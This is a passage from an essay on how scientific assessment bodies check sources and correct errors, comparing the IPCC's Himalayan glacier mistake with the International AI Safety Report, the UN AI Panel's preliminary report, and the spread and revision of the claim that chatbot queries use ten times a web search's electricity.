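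A third topic was chapter scientists, assistants who are often early in their careers and help a chapter's authors with tasks such as managing references. Their role is close to the one PBL proposed, in which people would be paid to check citations and numbers. But according to the record of Skea's remarks, they have "no standing whatsoever" in the rules, and Bureau members could not agree whether they belong to the support units or form a new category. Most of those who wanted to recognise them spoke of training, youth and regional balance, and nobody on record proposed making them responsible for checking sources.

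The Bureau left some of the comments most closely related to the glacier case off its list. Edvin Aldrian raised gaps in quality control and said that chapters applied the guidelines on uncertainty inconsistently. According to the record, these points fell outside the topics under discussion, and the Bureau did not forward them. Germany complained that the IPCC publishes errors differently for different reports, and that a government that submits a correction may not learn that it has been altered. Skea noted that a trivial mistake, such as misdescribing a line in a graph, counts as more than a misprint and so triggers the error protocol's longer procedure. The Bureau also left the error protocol off its list.

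### What governments decided

Governments added many topics of their own in submissions from 19 delegations, which the IPCC (2026) collected during the Bangkok meeting. Some of these submissions conflict. Saudi Arabia wanted Review Editors to ensure that authors fully consider substantive comments, but would let the editors look for reviewers only on topics with low confidence or strong disagreement. India opposed having them look for reviewers at all, saying it would overburden them, and said that authors needed more time to deal with the growing number of comments. Russia wanted experts nominated by governments to have unconditional priority. That would make the selection of authors depend less on expertise, since the Council had heard that governments do not always nominate their best candidates.

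India, Panama and Saudi Arabia also wanted to make research from developing countries easier to use, including credible work that had not been peer reviewed. That would increase the need for authors who can judge which work is credible.

Discussion at the meeting stalled over how to proceed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes wide support for a task group that would work between meetings, and objections from India and Saudi Arabia to its timing and to the use of the Bureau's list. The IPCC's legal officer advised that changes in practice or guidance could address all twelve topics, although conflicts of interest would be better handled by amending the rules. Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya opposed wording in a draft decision that described the procedures as robust and as having worked well. Colombia suggested declaring the review over until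 2031, and Saudi Arabia replied that the review had only just begun.

In the final text, published in *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026), the IPCC thanked the Bureau, noted "the diversity of views" and promised to consider the review "at future sessions, as appropriate". It set no date, created no task group and changed no rules.

A dispute over the timetable of the seventh assessment then took up much of the year. At the October session in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when to publish the three volumes, and Skea suspended the talks (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). The session resumed online in early December with only the timetable and the budget on its agenda (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026). Governments agreed the budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but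 defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

The timetable matters for accuracy as well as politics. Under the options considered in October, Working Group II would have finished between July 2028 and April 2029. The earlier dates would give its authors less than three years after their selection to finish. In 2010, Lal had asked the IPCC to stop letting deadlines override quality. Those who want the earlier dates answer that a late report would miss the United Nations' 2028 stocktake of climate action and be less useful to the governments that asked for it.

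### Artificial intelligence and invented references

The IPCC's procedures for writing reports do not mention artificial intelligence (AI). Governments approved a workshop on its role in assessments in February 2025, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records. A year later, participants at a meeting on methods of assessment strongly agreed that the IPCC needs some kind of standing body to write and update guidance. They agreed more easily on general principles than on what authors may do. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, one of the IPCC's Vice-Chairs, wanted the IPCC to approve each use of AI in advance, while Skea recommended waiting for the meeting's report.

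In Bangkok, Finland asked for formal requirements on the use of AI, and Kenya asked for safeguards on integrity and equal access. Iraq said AI could save time. Russia and Saudi Arabia insisted that authors must not treat AI as an authoritative source, and Russia called any reference to AI in a report unacceptable.

A ban on citing AI would miss the more likely problem, which is that language models sometimes produce references to works that do not exist. These references have plausible authors and titles, so they look like citations of scholars rather than of AI.

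Invented citations have already appeared in a report that a government paid for. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the automated system that penalises welfare recipients. The consultancy Deloitte wrote the review under a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to repay part of its fee. The Associated Press reported that October that, according to the department, the findings and recommendations had not changed.

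Rudge first became suspicious of a book attributed to a colleague, a professor of public law. He had never heard of it, and its title lay outside her field. He knew the field well enough to spot the problem immediately, much as Kaser did with the glacier error. But anyone could have found the problem by searching a library catalogue, and apparently nobody did so before publication.

The IPCC requires authors to review the quality of each source, which presupposes that the source exists. That was a safe assumption for most of the IPCC's history. The Asia chapter's sources were poor, but a reader could find the WWF report and see what it contained. Working Group II's 2022 volume cites more than 34,000 works. At five minutes each, confirming that they all exist would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Software could confirm most of them much faster, and chapter scientists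 could check the rest. Checking whether each work supports the sentence that cites it would take far longer, and would sometimes need someone from the right field.

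## Reports on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 30 governments agreed to develop a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to produce it. The resulting International AI Safety Report is now in its second full edition. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and two Co-Chairs, one of whom is Bengio. The UN Panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

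Like the IPCC, both bodies mainly survey other people's findings so that governments can act on them. Both also cover subjects far from computer science, such as pathogens, wages and, in the UN Panel's case, the electricity and water that data centres use. An AI researcher writing about these subjects is in much the same position as the Asia team was when it wrote about glaciers.

### Review and sources in the International AI Safety Report

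*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage review. First, outside experts chosen for each subject are sent early drafts to read. A consolidated draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior advisers, and to companies and civil society groups. The IPCC's Asia chapter had nothing like the first stage, since the IPCC waited to see who would comment and did not pick specialists to send the text to.

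The list of reviewers includes people from well outside AI, such as the labour economist David Autor. But it does not show who reviewed which section, so readers cannot tell whether a biologist read the pages on biological weapons or an economist read those on jobs.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the written rules, which give the Chair the final decision on the scope, the writing team and the wording. The writers take up comments "where appropriate", and nobody has the job of a Review Editor. If members of the Expert Advisory Panel still disagree with a near-final draft, they can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, but an outside specialist whose objection the writers reject has no such right. The rules do not require anyone to publish the comments and replies, so outsiders could not trace an ignored objection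 as the InterAcademy Council traced David Saltz's.

The UK government wrote these rules for the first report and said they should be reviewed and updated before any later one. Their web page, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), lists only one change up to July 2025, to the advisory panel's membership.

Under the rules, "not all sources used will be peer-reviewed" because the field moves so fast. Authors must cite only "high-quality sources" and acknowledge the limits of their evidence, but the rules do not define high quality. Bengio and colleagues add a safeguard that the IPCC lacks by putting an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company published or whose authors are mostly from AI companies.

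The editors do not apply the asterisk as they define it. They left it off a 2022 OpenAI paper on training language models with human feedback and the 2024 *Nature* article on AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure system from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Both appeared in peer-reviewed venues, so the editors may have starred only unreviewed industry work. A reader who relies on the printed definition will still mistake both for independent research.

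The rules contain no procedure for correcting a published edition. The page for the first full report, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), records only added translations before the report moved to its own website. Since October 2025 Bengio's team has also issued shorter Key Updates, because the field changes too quickly for one report a year, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). An update can replace an old figure without identifying the old one as wrong.

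The 2026 edition also covers fewer subjects. The first edition addressed environmental impacts, bias, privacy and copyright, which the second leaves to others, including the UN Panel. Bengio said this was to concentrate on risks at the frontier of the technology, but dropping a subject is also an honest way for a report to avoid claims outside its writers' fields.

### The UN Panel's missing rules

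The UN Panel had published far less about its methods by July 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the Panel's rules of procedure would be set. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel has no public method for weighing evidence or for reaching conclusions when members disagree. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

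The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) took three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Its account of the process mentions no outside review before publication and describes the text as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". Like the Asia chapter's title page, the list of members gives names and countries but not fields. Elsewhere the Panel's disciplines are listed as technical and applied AI; safety and infrastructure; and policy, ethics and impact. Some members may know biology or labour economics well, but readers cannot tell who wrote or checked the passages on those subjects.

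The Panel has published no rule on sources. Its 386 references include many preprints, posts on the websites of Google and Anthropic, and a study of AI toys that the reference list labels unpublished. The Panel has also published no procedure for corrections, though it promises progressive updates and thematic briefs.

| Question | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
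| Who checks claims outside the authors' fields? | Volunteer reviewers; Co-chairs should seek complete coverage | Outside subject experts read early drafts | No published rule |
| Who makes authors answer objections? | Review Editors, though authors decide the text | Nobody; the Chair decides the text | No published rule |
| What may authors cite? | Journals first; reports allowed, blogs excluded | "High-quality" sources; asterisks for industry work | No published rule |
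| How do errors get corrected? | Error protocol | No published procedure | No published procedure |

Agreement between the two AI reports is weaker evidence than it may seem. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, two of the UN Panel's members were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the UN Panel cites that report repeatedly. This overlap is far more open than the overlap among the news outlets that repeated the glacier date, but a government that finds the same statement in both reports should not treat it as two independent findings.

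### Slips in the preliminary report

The UN Panel's text contains several mistakes that a reader can find without specialist knowledge. In the executive summary, the part busy officials are most likely to read, the Panel states that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". In the chapter on the economy, it writes that roughly 60 per cent of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary changes the year, replaces "roughly" with "over", and leaves out the country, so an American finding reads like a fact about the world. Kotlyakov's estimate lost its scope in much the same way when the world's glaciers became "the glacier".

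The Panel also states that schools have seen gains from AI tools when teachers were well prepared, but it cites a 2017 article about One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children computers. That programme's results cannot show what AI tools do for pupils, and anyone who read the article's title would have had reason to check the citation.

A passage on cybersecurity describes a "1,000% surge" in the discovery of flaws in the Firefox browser, from between 20 and 30 fixes a month to 423. That is a rise of about 1,300 per cent from 30, or about 2,000 per cent from 20. The chapter on human rights says that 99 per cent of deepfake videos target women and girls. An earlier chapter makes a similar claim only about pornographic deepfakes, and the 99 per cent figure probably described those too.

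None of these four errors is as serious as the 2035 date. The Firefox error makes the change look smaller than it was, and the Panel's main conclusions do not depend on any of the four. The Panel also had only three months. But PBL and the investigators of the glacier error found the same kinds of error in the IPCC's report: a missing qualifier, a citation that does not match the claim, and a sum that does not add up. Two or three careful readers with time to check the sources would probably have removed them.

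### The chatbot and the web search

The claim that asking a chatbot a question takes about ten times as much electricity as searching the web has spread much further than any of these. Like the glacier date, it began with a remark to a journalist.

In February 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much money as a keyword search. That October the data scientist Alex de Vries used the remark to estimate electricity use in an article in the journal *Joule*. He multiplied a figure of 0.3 watt-hours for a Google search by ten and suggested that a chatbot's answer used about 3 watt-hours.

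A tenfold difference in cost need not mean a tenfold difference in electricity, because cost covers chips and buildings as well as power. ZME Science reports that Google published the search figure in 2009 and has not published another, so the ratio compares a 2023 chatbot with a search engine from 14 years earlier.

De Vries had a second line of evidence, which makes his article much better supported than the glacier date. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis had estimated how much computing ChatGPT needed, and de Vries converted this into electricity, which gave 2.9 watt-hours per request. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* points out that the conversion assumed servers running at maximum power, so the result was closer to an upper limit than an average.

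The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, printed 0.3 and 2.9 watt-hours side by side in its electricity report of January 2024. By June, newspapers were crediting the same numbers to other institutions. The Star's *Power grab* (2024) attributed them to the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry body, and cited the bank Goldman Sachs for the tenfold comparison. It said that chatbots "need 2.9 watt-hours" to answer a request, although the figure was originally an upper limit. One article's estimate now seemed to have the support of three institutions.

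Some official writers were more careful. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned in its chapter on the environment that figures for AI's energy use "largely rely on estimates" and that companies had published too little information.

### How the estimate fell

Early in 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, worked the figure out again for GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Epoch AI assumed that the model uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers that it learns in training) for each token, or piece of a word, that it produces. Each parameter takes two calculations per token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes

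2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10¹⁴ calculations.

Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of the time, could do almost 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but in practice might manage a tenth of that. The answer therefore takes about one second of one chip's time. Including its share of the server and the building, each chip draws up to 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumed 70 per cent of that, or 1,050 watts, which over one second uses about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the earlier estimate.

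Three changes in the assumptions would by themselves explain the tenfold gap. SemiAnalysis had assumed answers of 2,000 tokens, four times as long, and 175 billion parameters, 1.75 times as many. De Vries had assumed full power instead of 70 per cent, a factor of about 1.4. These multiply to ten, so other differences, such as the older, less efficient chips SemiAnalysis assumed, must roughly cancel out.

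Company figures soon supported the same conclusion. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, according to The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search*. Google then published a figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median text prompt to its Gemini model. If these figures are right, a simple question to a chatbot uses about as much electricity as Google said a search used in 2009.

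In *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, Ritchie (2025) acknowledged that the 3 watt-hours in her earlier calculations might have been ten times too high. She had been content to overestimate. The IEA has also changed the figures it uses. Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that its latest report quotes the two company figures.

The old number was still in use in August 2026, when the Global Footprint Network (2026), which measures humanity's demands on nature, published a note on how much electricity its own use of AI consumes. It had asked chatbots how much energy they use, and they gave figures of 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours. It then compared its estimates with de Vries's article, found his about ten times higher, and took the gap as a possible sign of bias in the lower ones. Chatbots are a poor source for this because they cannot measure their own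 energy use and can only repeat what people have written. But the Global Footprint Network said that considerable uncertainty remained and gave an address for corrections, which is more than either of the large AI reports has done in its published rules.

The lower figures also have limits. Altman gave his in passing in an essay, and outsiders cannot check it. Epoch AI estimated that a question with a 10,000-token document attached would use about 2.5 watt-hours, and one with a 100,000-token document almost 40. Models that reason at length or work as agents also use more energy than a model that answers at once. The figure of 0.3 watt-hours therefore applies to a short exchange with a model of early 2025, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the energy needed to use AI in late 2026.

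### The two chains compared

| | Glacier date | Chatbot electricity |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | A glaciologist's reported remarks to journalists, 1999 | A company chairman's remark to Reuters, 2023 |
| What changed in copying | World's glaciers became Himalayan; 2350 became 2035 | Cost became electricity; an upper limit became a typical value |
| Peer-reviewed support | None | An article in *Joule* |
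| Official body that repeated it | IPCC, 2007 | IEA, 2024 |
| Was it right when made? | No | Probably too high, by an uncertain amount |
| How it ended | Formal withdrawal after 33 months | Newer figures, with the old one still in use |

The first halves of the two chains are very similar. In each, a number was attached to a spoken remark, the conditions on that number were dropped, and a respected body gave the figure undeserved credibility. Later readers then cited that body. Roger Pielke's complaint about the laundering of grey literature applies equally to the chatbot figure and the glacier claim.

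The difference in accuracy is important, though. No scientific evidence ever supported the 2035 date, whereas De Vries calculated his figure from stated assumptions, and it was consistent with other evidence from the time. Epoch AI cites a measurement of about 4 watt-hours per query for BLOOM, a research model of similar size that ran in 2022 on machines with little traffic. Epoch AI also accepts that, under different assumptions, even a GPT-4o query could use between 1 and 4 watt-hours, or as little as 0.1.

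The estimate's weak point was its assumption that an answer runs to 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. In one large collection of real conversations, the average was only about 260 tokens. If electricity use rises in proportion to the length of the answer, assuming 500 tokens would have cut de Vries's figure to about 0.7 watt-hours, even on 2023 hardware. Better chips and more efficient models account for the rest of the fall. The estimate was therefore partly wrong from the start and partly outdated by later improvements, but only OpenAI has the data needed to determine exactly how much each contributed.

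This was also an unusual out-of-field problem. The IEA's staff are experts on electricity, but the doubtful assumption was about how much people and chatbots write to each other. A question about a chatbot's electricity use is hybridized in Ballantyne's sense, so even an excellent energy specialist can miss a flaw like this one.

### Claims with no physical limit

Georg Kaser recognized that the glacier date was wrong because it implied an impossible rate of melting, but a similar check would not have exposed the chatbot figure. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT's users sent about a billion messages a day. Those messages would require a steady 125 megawatts at 3 watt-hours each, or 12.5 megawatts at 0.3 watt-hours each. A large technology company could plausibly use either amount.

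Forecasts about AI are even harder to test. The UN Panel lists estimates of AI's effect on the economy that range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output grows tenfold. Many economists find one end of that range far-fetched, but their objection rests on a view of how businesses and workers will respond, whereas Kaser's rested on how much heat it takes to melt ice. A specialist reader can say which assumptions a forecast depends on and whether other specialists share them, but can't be expected to call the forecast impossible.

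AI reports can also go out of date quickly, even when nobody has made a mistake. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence from before December 2025 and wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of such tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, half an hour would become between 100 minutes and four hours within a year. The measured retreat rates in the Asia chapter, by contrast, were still good evidence years later because glaciers change slowly.

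Outsiders also have less access to evidence about AI than about glaciers. Anyone with permission can measure the snout of a glacier, and satellites photograph the rest. A chatbot's electricity use, its pre-release tests and the number of people who misuse it are known mainly to the company that released it. An outside specialist who doubts a published figure often has no second measurement to compare it with.

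### Whether stricter source rules would help

After the glacier error, many people wanted the IPCC to rely only on peer-reviewed work. In AI, that rule would sometimes exclude better evidence than it kept. In the summer of 2025, for example, an author looking for the electricity use of a chatbot query could choose between de Vries's article in a scientific journal, Epoch AI's newsletter and a remark in Altman's essay. An author following the IPCC's current annex on sources would have used the journal article's figure of 3 watt-hours.

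Security research gives a stronger example. The UN Panel's account of AI systems that find software flaws relies on reports by Anthropic, which built the model, and on a blog post by Mozilla's Firefox developers. No journal could have reviewed that work in the few weeks before the Panel wrote about it. The evidence is still unusually solid, because a program either has a given flaw or doesn't, and engineers have to find the flaw before they can repair it.

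Tucker and colleagues object that the UN Panel warns about developers largely testing their own systems, but then bases its claims about capabilities on developers' evidence without explaining how it allows for this. They are right that the Panel should explain, because a company has reasons to make its model look powerful to customers and safe to regulators. Readers can learn only that the problem exists from an asterisk in the reference list.

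A better rule would be to judge a source by what readers can check. Epoch AI set out every assumption, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the calculation. Readers can also find its slips. It gives the average length of an answer as 261 tokens in one place and 269 in another, and equates 500 tokens first with a full page and later with half a page. Neither slip affects the result. Altman's figure may be more accurate, since he has access to the data, but he offered nothing to check. The WWF report of 2005 would also have failed this test, because it gave no reasoning for the 2035 date.

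Authors can still use a company's unsupported claim if they present it as the company's claim. For example, "OpenAI's chief executive says 0.34 watt-hours" is true even if the number is wrong.

### Checks that the glacier case supports

The easiest check is to open every cited source and compare it with the sentence that relies on it. At 20 minutes each, the UN Panel's 386 references would take one person a little over three weeks. That person would need no training in AI to catch the laptop study or the missing country in the jobs figure. But a claim can match its source and still be wrong, since the WWF report did contain the date 2035 and *Joule* does contain the figure of 3 watt-hours. The checker should therefore trace any number that reaches a summary back to a measurement, a calculation or somebody's opinion. For the chatbot claim, that takes only one or two more steps.

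Each passage also needs a reader who works on its subject. Bengio's team already sends early drafts to such people, so it could record who read each passage and publish the list with the report. The team would then see before publication which passages no specialist had read. A hybrid question would need more than one reader. Companies employ many of the people who know most about frontier models, and excluding them would lose their knowledge. Naming them beside the passages they read would at least let others judge whether they had a conflict of interest.

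Specialist comments achieve little if the authors can set them aside, as the Asia team did with Hayley Fowler's. Someone outside the writing team should be able to hold back a passage until its authors answer a serious objection. Neither AI body has published a rule giving anyone this power, but proposals for the UN Panel came close. The AI Policy Lab (2025) at Umeå University, where Tucker and colleagues work, suggested a Scientific Advisory Board for oversight and peer review. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an Advisory Council that could amend the text and approve the final report, by a two-thirds majority if necessary.

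The Oxford proposal was partly meant to win political support, and a vote is a poor test of whether a number is right. A council could just as easily remove a true statement that embarrassed its members. The Umeå version would better address the problem in the glacier case. Its board would still need limits, because specialists can be wrong, as V. K. Raina was about how glaciers respond to warming. A workable rule would be that the board can delay a passage and demand a written answer or a second specialist's opinion, but can't write text of its own.

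Some errors will still get through, and readers need somewhere to report them. The IPCC's error protocol is a useful model, but it is slow. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete may double once or twice while a disputed claim goes through it. The protocol also excludes later research, which suits a body that reports every six or seven years on a slowly changing climate. A report on AI would need a public log with one kind of entry for statements that were wrong when printed and another for statements that have since gone out of date, and De Vries's figure would need both.
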